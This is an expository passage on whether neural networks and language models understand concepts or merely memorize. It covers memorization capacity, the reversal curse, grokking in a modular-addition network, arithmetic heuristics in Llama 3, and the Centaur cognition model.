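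The last premise is out of date for many models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, that responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to descriptions in several languages. Some models also learn from actions, for example by running a program they have written and receiving a reward if it works. Bender and Koller's conclusion is about systems trained only on form, so it does not cover these models. Searle's conclusion does, because he thought a camera only gives the room more symbols. Developers can make up for a shortage of pictures and actions, but if Searle is right, no training data will give a model understanding.

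Experts were divided even about models trained on text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The argument does not prove that half wrong, but it does identify a real handicap, since a model trained only on text lacks even the blind speaker's experience of holding a tomato.

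### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to make progress by looking inside the models. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a system connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. A model has it when it forms a feature, a direction in its activations that corresponds to that thing. For the Golden Gate Bridge, Beckmann and Queloz ask whether the feature responds to the bridge however a user describes it, and whether it responds more strongly to this bridge than to other famous landmarks. They also ask whether the model could apply the feature wrongly, and whether changing the feature changes what the model writes, which researchers test by steering.

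The steering test matters because researchers can often extract information that a system doesn't use. Millière and Buckner give the example of throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out from the ripples the word they spelled, but the pond doesn't represent that word. None of these tests quite covers Evans's generality constraint. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model can activate features for tallness, symmetry and a peak together when it reads about the Matterhorn, but a thinker also has to represent the thing that is tall.

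At the next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to represent facts. For example, it links the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco and with 1937, the year the bridge opened. These links are fixed, but a model can also update links as it reads, as Othello-GPT does with each move.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network trained on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network only memorized the sums in its training data, but after much more training it could calculate sums outside that data.

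These tiers describe what a model can do, though it may not do it every time. Beckmann and Queloz think that large models contain a "motley mix" of concepts, rules, memorized answers and crude heuristics, many of which run at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at roughly 92 while others compute the last digit, and together they give 95.

In a more worrying example, from logic, researchers have found a mechanism in language models that follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. A model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one with sensible premises.

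Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a long run of right answers can't show whether a model is relying on a unifying principle or on many heuristics. Even a model that contains the right concept therefore doesn't warrant the trust that a person with the concept would. They grant that people use heuristics too, but say that people can override them and look for simpler explanations. This contrast seems overdrawn, because many of the drilled students in the water-jar experiment failed to override their habit, and people are more likely to accept a syllogism if they believe its conclusion.

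### How reliable a concept has to be

Freeborn reaches a similar view from a more general definition of understanding, meant for neural networks of all kinds. On this definition, a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate model of the target that tracks the property without memorizing it. The model must also have stable links to the target, and the system must be able to use it to derive predictions. Freeborn counts the links as part of the system, including the convention that assigns each Othello symbol to a square, so understanding belongs to the whole arrangement. This resembles the reply to Searle that attributes understanding to the whole room rather than to the man inside it.

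What separates such a model from memorization is compression. A rule H compresses a body of data D when

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers fill a long table, while the instructions for adding take a few lines and leave nothing over.

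But compression is not enough. The faulty method that drops the carry compresses a table of sums without carrying just as well as the correct method does. Freeborn therefore also requires that a system's answers stay the same when someone changes only what is irrelevant to them. Moving 2 from one number to the other doesn't change their sum, so 47 + 38 and 45 + 40 should give the same answer. The faulty method gives 75 for the first and 85 for the second.

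According to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, neural networks often acquire real understanding by this standard, but in patches that each work only locally. Training finds patchwork solutions easily, and once the loss is low, it puts little pressure on the network to replace them with something more unified. Freeborn is more forgiving of this than Beckmann and Queloz, because much human understanding is piecemeal too. A physicist catching a ball, for example, does not solve Newton's equations. But Freeborn is more cautious than they are about language models. The paper's examples are small networks in well-defined domains such as geometry and Othello, and Freeborn leaves open whether large models understand language and whether that would give them any understanding of the world. Freeborn calls the definition deliberately thin, so a sceptic could accept that some networks meet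 it and still deny that they have concepts in any richer sense.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a stricter requirement. She thinks the core of understanding is being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* (early 2024). She says people can do this because their concepts are mental models that let them predict what will happen in situations new to them.

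Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles. If *cdef* becomes *cdeg*, then *qrst* should become *qrsu*. But if *b* and *u* swap places in the alphabet, so that *b* comes after *t*, the answer is *qrsb*. People did well with both the normal and the altered alphabets, while all the GPT models tested did worse with the altered ones.

Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but Mitchell's standard doesn't depend on it. Beckmann and Queloz reply to critics like Mitchell that a model may firmly grasp principles it formed in training and still be poor at discovering new ones on the spot. They call the first ability crystallized understanding and the second fluid understanding, and they think both count as understanding. This is a reasonable defence of the network that learned to add on a clock. It is a weaker defence of the model given syllogisms,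 because that model contains the right mechanism but another one interferes with it.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliable a system must be before it counts as having a concept. Mitchell's standard is more useful to someone deciding whether to depend on a model, because having the right mechanism doesn't help if the model used a shortcut to produce its answer. But someone trying to improve the model needs to know whether it has a mechanism to strengthen.

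Most of the people in this dispute could accept the following tests of whether a system has a concept, such as that of a bird, though Searle would deny that passing them all is enough:

- It sorts new and untypical cases correctly, including penguins and mechanical robins, whether it meets them in words, in pictures or through some instrument.
- It draws the right conclusions about a new case, and changes them when a relevant fact changes but not when only the wording does.
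- It can combine the concept with others in ways that were not in its training data, and can say what follows.
- Its mistakes are mistakes by some standard other than its own output, and when someone corrects one, it also corrects the answers that depended on it.
- Something inside it tracks birds, and when researchers alter that and nothing else, its answers about birds change as they predicted.

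## How neural networks memorize and when they find a general rule

Real neural networks can memorize a long list of arbitrary answers, like the lookup machine Block imagined. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as ships, frogs and lorries, and gave each photograph a random label, so that nothing in a picture could help to predict its label. Ordinary image networks still learned every assigned label, but they did no better than chance on new photographs. Training took only a little longer than it did with the true labels.

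When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the true labels, it got well over 80% of new photographs right. The network had plenty of room to memorize its training data, so this result counts against the view that networks generalize because they have no room to memorize. A perfect score on the training data is therefore compatible with either pure memorization or a good general rule.

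### How much a model can memorize

A model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorized it or predicted it from general patterns. For instance, a model that correctly gives 2 to the power 100 could have seen the answer or calculated it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorization from generalization by measuring information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

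Their definitions use entropy. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to write down X, and H(X | Y) is the number it still takes for someone who already has Y. Let X be the training data, Θ the general pattern behind the data, and Θ̂ the trained model. Then the information that the model holds about its training data is the number of bits that having the model saves:

mem(X, Θ̂) = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂)

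Some of this saving comes from general patterns such as grammar, which would help just as much with other text. To leave that part out, imagine two people who both have the general pattern, only one of whom also has the model. The model now saves only

mem_U(X, Θ̂, Θ) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorization, and they call the remainder, mem − mem_U, generalization. They use "generalization" to mean an amount of stored information, not a score on new cases, though a model needs that information to do well on them.

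Nobody has the true general pattern of English, so in practice a larger model trained on much more text takes its place. Encoding a text with a model takes about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives the text. Suppose the larger model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the model under study gives it 1 in 2¹⁰. The sentence takes 40 bits with the larger model and 10 with the model under study, so the model under study has memorized about 30 bits of it. This method underestimates memorization if the larger model has memorized the sentence too, because the difference shrinks and the sentence looks like part of the general pattern.

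Random text avoids this problem because it has no general pattern. Morris and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and each sequence carries 704. They trained small models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The models memorized small sets completely, but with larger sets the total amount they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, could hold about 25 million bits, or about 35,000 sequences.

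The same rate gives a limit for a large model. One with 8 billion parameters could memorize

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

which is 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes. That is almost 2,000 times as much as the model could memorize. Their figure for the text looks low, since 15 trillion tokens of English at about four characters each would come to some 60 terabytes, but a higher figure only makes the gap wider. A fairer comparison would allow for the fact that ordinary text is repetitive. Even if a good compression program could shrink the 7 terabytes to a tenth, the result would still be nearly 200 times too big.

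Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier one by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, based on facts instead of random tokens, was about 2. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method to Morris and colleagues on a different family of small networks and got only about 0.8. Nobody has filled a model with 8 billion parameters to capacity in this way. But the lower estimates leave a large model even less room to memorize, so they all support the conclusion that it cannot be a copy of its training data and that most of what it does with ordinary text must come from patterns that many passages share.

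Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. With little data, the models memorized much of it and did poorly on new text. They began to do better on new text only when the data exceeded their capacity, and the amount they memorized then fell. One possible explanation is that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and the shared information also applies to new text.

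### Repeated passages and rare facts

Models can recite famous speeches and software licences word for word despite their limited capacity, because the limit applies to the total and a model can use its capacity very unevenly. Suppose a speech contains 1,000 bits that the general pattern doesn't explain. The model with 8 billion parameters could hold 288,000 such speeches in 1% of its capacity. Repetition largely determines which passages it keeps, because each copy in the training data changes the parameters slightly more to make the same words more likely. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their text. When they trained on enough of it, their models could complete passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never processed.

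*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why models need more repetition to memorize some passages than others. It studies Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many versions of the models saved during training. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For memorized passages that occur more than five times in the data, training on other text tended to undo the memorization, so the model needed further copies to restore it. Training on other text hardly affected memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, which may be why a few copies were enough. This explanation is promising but not established, because each group had only 32 passages and the researchers simulated the effect of each copy instead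 of finding the real copies in the data.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may also have to memorize some rare examples to do well. Real data usually contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. A set of bird photographs might include thousands of sparrows and only one kakapo, a large flightless parrot. A learner can't tell from one photograph whether the label "kakapo" is correct, but memorizing it gives the learner a good chance of identifying the next kakapo, which it would otherwise get wrong. One such error hardly affects overall accuracy, but rare kinds may together make up a large share of future cases. A learner that didn't memorize single examples would then do worse on new data. Facts such as a minor poet's birthplace can't be worked out from a general rule at all, so a model has to memorize them.

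This may be one reason why larger models learn more obscure things. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often a task comes up multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to a common task and 10% to a rare one. If two features help with the common task by 1 and 0.2, their utilities are 0.9 and 0.18. A feature that helps with the rare task by 1 has a utility of only 0.1. A network with room for two features will use both for the common task, even though the second helps little, while a network with room for three will also learn the rare task.

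Huang and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on mixtures like this. Small networks learned a little of a rare task each time they encountered it, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Large networks lost less, so they could build on what they had already learned. When the researchers mixed new tasks into the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. This effect applies to rare skills as well as rare facts, so a larger model does not use all its extra parameters to store answers.

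### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A model can store a text perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

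When each person had only one biography, the model could complete the biographies almost word for word, but it answered only about 10% of the questions about the second half of the people. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the facts in a different order, it answered about 97%. The activations suggested that, with one biography each, the model could produce the employer only after going through the sentences before it, like someone who has to sing a song from the beginning to find a line in the middle, whereas with varied biographies the employer was already available from the person's name. Ausubel's condition that a link should hold however the idea is worded therefore matters for networks too. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved the model's answers about people with a single biography, so it seems to have learned a better way of storing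 biographies in general.

Another failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The models could then complete the sentence from her name, but could not say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Results were similar for real facts. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

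The way language models learn makes this less surprising. When the training program reaches the film title in that sentence, it adjusts the parameters to make the title more likely after the name, but never to make the name more likely after the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a test of reversal also has to be fair, because swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always preserve its truth. "A robin is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a robin". The film example is fair because anyone who accepts the first statement about Daphne Barrington must accept the second.

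People are much better than models at drawing inferences from the same learned facts. For *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland invented rankings of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners practised true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein". The test included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln", and statements about people further apart in the ranking. After further training on the practised statements, three models with about 70 billion parameters got all of them right but scored no better than chance on the reversed ones. The people averaged between 86% and 90% on the whole test. The comparison slightly favours people, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 volunteers for not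 learning the practised statements well enough.

Of the 54 people who remained, 37 said they had the complete ranking in mind during the test, though nobody had told them to work one out. These 37 got nearly everything right, while the others did worse, especially on statements about people who were not neighbours in the ranking. The models did much better when the practised statements were in the prompt instead of in the training data, though still not as well as the people. So the models could often draw these conclusions from statements in the prompt, but they tended not to draw them while learning.

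Newer training methods can largely remove the reversal curse, at least in small experiments. One approach hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to produce the director's name from the film. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two versions of this with ordinary next-token training. On invented celebrities, ordinary training gave almost no correct reversals, while a fill-in-the-blank model reached 86% and a next-token model trained on sentences with blanks reached 45%. On comparisons between nonsense words, the two methods reached 60% and 17%. Both scored zero when training never hid the name the model later had to produce.

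Diffusion language models, which learn to restore damaged text instead of predicting the next token, can also reverse facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy for ordinary next-token models that changes only the training data. The reversal curse is therefore not an inherent limit of neural networks.

A model that can answer in both directions may not have grasped a single fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. They also looked for a consistent change in activations from any fact to its reverse, but a simple classifier could not tell this change from the change to certain other facts. The models seem to have stored "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" as two entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge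 that their test could have missed a more complicated link. But if they are right, a buyer who gets correct answers in both directions may only have found two memorized answers.

These problems probably affect large models less when the facts are well known, because such facts appear on the internet many times, in many wordings and in both directions. The risk is greater for a fact that appears in only one document, such as a clause in a company's own rules. Someone who wants a model to use such a document would do better to put it in the prompt than to train the model on it once.

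### How a network learned to add on a clock

The clearest case of a network moving from memorized answers to a general rule is a small network that adds numbers on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz use it as their example of principled understanding. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost exactly how the network does this.

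The network adds numbers from 0 to 112, with sums that wrap around at 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained it on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest as a test. It soon got all the training sums right, but it did badly on the test sums for thousands more epochs, or passes through the training data. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

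The finished network treats each number as a turn around a circle. In the simplest version of the method, the circle has 113 evenly spaced marks, so each unit is a turn of 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. For the sum 100 + 50, where the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37, the number 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159.3 degrees. The first layer represents the turn for a number *a* by its cosine and sine, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the size of one unit's turn.

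The middle of the network combines the two turns, using formulas familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 100 and 50, the combined turn is 477.9 degrees, which is a full circle plus 117.9 degrees, the position of mark 37. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because cosine and sine repeat after a full circle.

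The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score by turning back by *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For *c* = 37, the remaining turn is 150 − 37 = 113 units. This is exactly a full circle, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But 38 is only one mark away and scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network solves this by using several circles at once. On circle number *k*, one unit is *k* times as large a turn, so *w* = 2π*k*/113 in radians. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. The right answer, 37, gets 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. The wrong answer 38 gets

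0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97

The real network gives the five circles slightly different weights, but this simple sum of waves accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five from the output, but improved when they removed everything else.

Once they knew which five circles to look for, they could go back through training and test how far the network relied on them at each stage. They found three phases:

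- **Memorization**, up to about epoch 1,400. The network learned the training sums without using the five circles.
- **Circuit formation**, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The network came to rely more and more on the circles for the training sums. Its scores showed almost nothing of this, since it already got the training sums right and still got most of the test sums wrong.
- **Clean-up**, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The memorized answers faded away, and accuracy on the test sums jumped.

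The network therefore changed much more gradually than its scores did. The general rule was mostly in place before its scores jumped, but the remains of the memorized answers were still interfering with the rule.

Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, pushed the network to give up the memorized answers. Under weight decay, parameters shrink toward zero unless they help lower the loss. The rule gets all the sums right with smaller parameters than the memorized answers need, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never found the rule. With enough training data, the network improved on the training and test sums at the same time.

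Lack of room can't explain why this network stopped memorizing. Its roughly 226,000 parameters could hold about 800,000 bits at 3.6 bits each. The 3,800 training answers take just under 7 bits each, or about 26,000 bits in total. Even at Song and Ye's lower rate, the network had several times the room it needed. So the suggestion that models generalize because they run out of space is at best incomplete.

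Song and Ye offer a better explanation of when the delay occurs. They trained networks of many sizes on division with remainders, and measured how long each size took to learn the rule and to memorize the same amount of random data. Small networks found the rule first and showed no delay, even when they had room to memorize everything. Larger networks memorize much faster, so beyond a certain size they got the training examples right first and found the rule later. The size at which the two times were equal predicted fairly well where the delay began. Grokking seems to need a particular combination of data, size and training method, and a network can learn the same rule without grokking.

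### Different circuits for the same sums

Networks can learn to add on a clock in different ways. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second circuit, which they named the pizza, and called the first the clock. The clock circuit adds the two angles, while the pizza circuit finds the point halfway between the two points on the circle. The direction of that halfway point from the centre also depends on the sum, so later layers can compute the answer from it. Small changes to a network's design can determine which circuit it learns, and some networks contain both.

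McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two circuits are versions of one method. They compare it to an old theorem about remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. In the networks, each neuron, or single unit of the calculation, responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles. The groups from different circles overlap only around the right answer. Because 113 is prime, the groups cannot match remainders exactly, as they do for 7 and 13, but approximate groups are good enough.

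McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with different designs, depths and moduli. Whether two networks have learned the same rule therefore depends on how much detail the comparison includes, just as a child with an abacus and a child with a pencil both carry tens but move their hands differently. The shared method matters more for judging whether a network can be relied on to add, but the details also matter for repairing a network by changing its parameters.

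### Whether language models grok

These small networks train on the same few thousand sums over and over. A language model trains on a huge variety of text, most of it only once or a few times, so it may not memorize first and find rules later as they do. Three studies from 2026 followed language models through training and found three different patterns.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models learned the structure of numbers gradually, with no sudden jump. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on ordinary text and looked at how the models represented the numbers from 0 to 999. During training, the representations came to repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much like the circles in the clock network. At the same time, it became easier for a simple classifier to determine from the representations whether a number was even or what its last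 digit was.

The researchers also warn against treating a repeating pattern as proof that a model has learned something useful. An older type of network had an even stronger pattern, but the classifier could not read last digits from it at all. The frequencies of numbers in the text show the same pattern, because people write round numbers more often. This objection does not undermine the account of the clock network, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the circles, and the network then gave wrong answers.

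When Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums of numbers small enough to fit in one token, grokking reappeared, but unreliably. With one training method, a model grokked in one run but never generalized in another that differed only in its random starting point.

Language models seem to get grammar right on familiar phrases shortly before they do so on new ones. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested small models on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers split the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases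 100 to 900 training steps before they reached it on the others.

Muckatira and colleagues checked that random splits of the same sizes did not produce such delays. But phrases that appear word for word in a text also tend to consist of common words, so the models may just have learned the grammar of common words earlier. The researchers had also selected contrasts that the models learned neither too early nor too late to measure, and a sixth contrast that met these conditions showed no delay. The gap is also much smaller than in the clock network, which got every training sum right while still failing most of the others. The study is good evidence that familiar phrases help early in training, but weaker evidence that models memorize phrases first and then discover the grammar.

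Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found almost the opposite order. They tested which of two long-disputed views of how children learn language better describes GPT-2 small, an early language model. One view is that children store particular examples and only gradually generalize from them. The other is that they form broad categories early and fill in the details of each word later. To compare the two, Jian and Manning examined hundreds of copies of the model saved during its training.

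They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both can come before "to the", but different nouns follow, as in "give something to the public" and "walk to the airport". The two classes separated about 50 steps before the verbs within them began to differ. If the model had begun by memorizing examples, "give" and "sell" should have separated first, as it learned how each verb is used, and the classes should have emerged later. With another pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", the two changes happened together. Differences between individual verbs never came first. A simple program that only counted which words occurred with each verb showed the order that memorization predicts, so the early classes were not just a by-product of the text.

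New abilities also appeared abruptly and in a fixed order. The model began to distinguish verbs that need an object from those that don't within the first 100 training steps. It then learned the verb classes, and after about 1,000 steps it began to handle relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to". Unlike in grokking, no stage of memorizing examples came before these abrupt changes. The model's predictions for individual verbs in a class kept diverging until the end of training, so it learned how each verb is used as well as the general category. Jian and Manning studied only one small model, in English, and examined its predictions but not the mechanisms behind them.

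The last two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model might treat "give" and "sell" alike from the start and still do better with phrases it has often processed, because a rough category can help with every verb before it is precise enough for the unusual ones. Signs of memorization also appear while a model is still learning grammar. Eichin and colleagues found that the passages the Pythia models would end up memorizing began to stand out within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The models' basic grammar did not level off until about step 10,000.

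## Shortcuts, stored examples and performance on unfamiliar problems

The clock network learned one rule that covers every sum. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and they often do so without finding a single general rule. A model may combine many partial rules, compare a new case with stored examples, or use a shortcut. All three methods can give right answers to questions outside the training data, so none is simply rote learning. But they also lead to mistakes that someone who had the concept would not make.

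### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models to find out how they complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers concentrated on Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. When both numbers are 300 or less, it gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. The model has more than enough room to memorize all of the roughly 90,000 such additions, so its score doesn't show how it does them.

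To find the parts of the network that matter, the researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced one part's activations with those from another sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. Most of the computation happens at the equals sign. A few components copy the two numbers and the operation to that position, and the second half of the network's layers then produces the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, are needed.

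Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether a number is odd, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Some respond when the two numbers are the same, and in subtraction they raise the score of 0.

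No single neuron has to settle the answer. Suppose that only three neurons respond to 226 − 68, and that each gives one point to every number that fits its rule:

- The answer is between 150 and 180.
- The answer ends in 8.
- The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The range rule comes from a real neuron, and the other two are invented examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found. The number 158 fits all three rules and gets 3 points, while no other number gets more than 2. For example, 168 has the wrong remainder, 155 has the wrong last digit and 128 is out of range. But if the neuron for the last digit fails to respond, ten numbers between 152 and 179 tie on 2 points, and the model could do no better than guess among them. The real model uses many more neurons, which raise the scores by different amounts.

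Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, the model's accuracy on sums where that heuristic applies fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and its accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got most sums right because other heuristics also supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia, they removed 25 neurons per layer from several heuristics that applied to the same sum, which brought accuracy close to zero. Accuracy fell much less when they removed the same number of neurons at random.

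Llama 3 8B had more relevant heuristics, on average, for the sums it got wrong than for those it got right, so a lack of heuristics did not explain its mistakes. In the sums it got wrong, the neurons' total support for the right answer was somewhat weaker. A teacher can predict the next mistake of a child who forgets to carry, because the errors follow a recognizable pattern, but it is harder to predict when many small contributions will add up to too little support for the right answer.

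These heuristics differ somewhat from shortcuts. Adding columns without carrying gives a wrong answer whenever a sum needs a carry, whereas "the answer ends in 8" is true of 226 − 68 but incomplete. The clock network also adds up several weak indications, but its circles all follow one formula that works for every pair of numbers, while a collection of separate heuristics is not guaranteed to cover every case. Accuracy varies widely between models with this kind of mechanism. The researchers found it in both GPT-J, which got 9% of subtractions right, and Llama 3 70B, which got 99%.

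The researchers drew up the list of heuristics themselves, so they could only find patterns that people recognize, and about 9% of the important neurons matched none of the heuristics. The models read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work column by column as children do. Models that read one digit at a time may do arithmetic differently. A model that writes out its working or runs a calculator program doesn't need to produce the answer in one step.

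### Invented words

Language models also seem to rely on stored examples when they form new words. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity", as in "selfishness" and "availability". Someone given the invented adjective "friquish" will probably choose "friquishness", whether they follow a rule for adjectives in "-ish" or compare the word with "selfish". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are more useful for distinguishing rule-following from comparison, because some take "-ness" and others take "-ity".

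Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, made up 200 adjectives and compared the endings GPT-J added to them with those chosen by two simple programs that had learned from the same text. One program works out rules, and the other stores the words and picks the ending that the most similar ones take. The programs matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives with regular endings like "-ish". On adjectives ending in "-ous", the best version of the example-based program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time and the best rule-based version 66%. For "-ive" the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference small enough to be chance.

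Better evidence comes from real words. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that are common in its training text than about rare ones, even when the nouns were formed from adjectives with an ending as regular as "-ish". A rule that adds "-ness" to every such adjective would treat common and rare words alike, so Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rules here. That conclusion seems too strong, because a network that used a rule and also stored common words would show the same pattern.

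People also seem to form these nouns by analogy, but they appear to count each word they know once, however often they have met it, while GPT-J is influenced by every occurrence. For the invented adjective "pepulative", counting each word once favours "pepulativity", because 88 real adjectives ending in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". But GPT-J's training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times, and GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness".

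Twenty-two native speakers judged the invented words. An example-based program that counted each word once matched the majority's choices best, with 76% agreement on "-ive" and 64% on "-ous". GPT-J's agreement was 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a larger and newer model, had only 44% and 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the best program missed many of the majority's choices, so it doesn't fully explain what people do either.

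According to exemplar theory, a model can generalize by analogy and still have concepts. But GPT-J doesn't seem to treat 1,544 occurrences of a word as one word. Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* reports that Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, thinks this is probably one reason models need far more text than people do. Both models are now old, and the tests covered a small part of English.

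### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each next choice in records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each record describes in plain English what a participant was told, saw and chose, and often what happened next.

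The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments and 0.58 for the original Llama. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, so Centaur typically gave that choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices well when a familiar experiment was about magic carpets instead of spaceships, when a gambling task had three options instead of two, and to some extent on logic problems, which its training data did not include. Binz and colleagues described such a model as an important step towards a unified theory of the mind.

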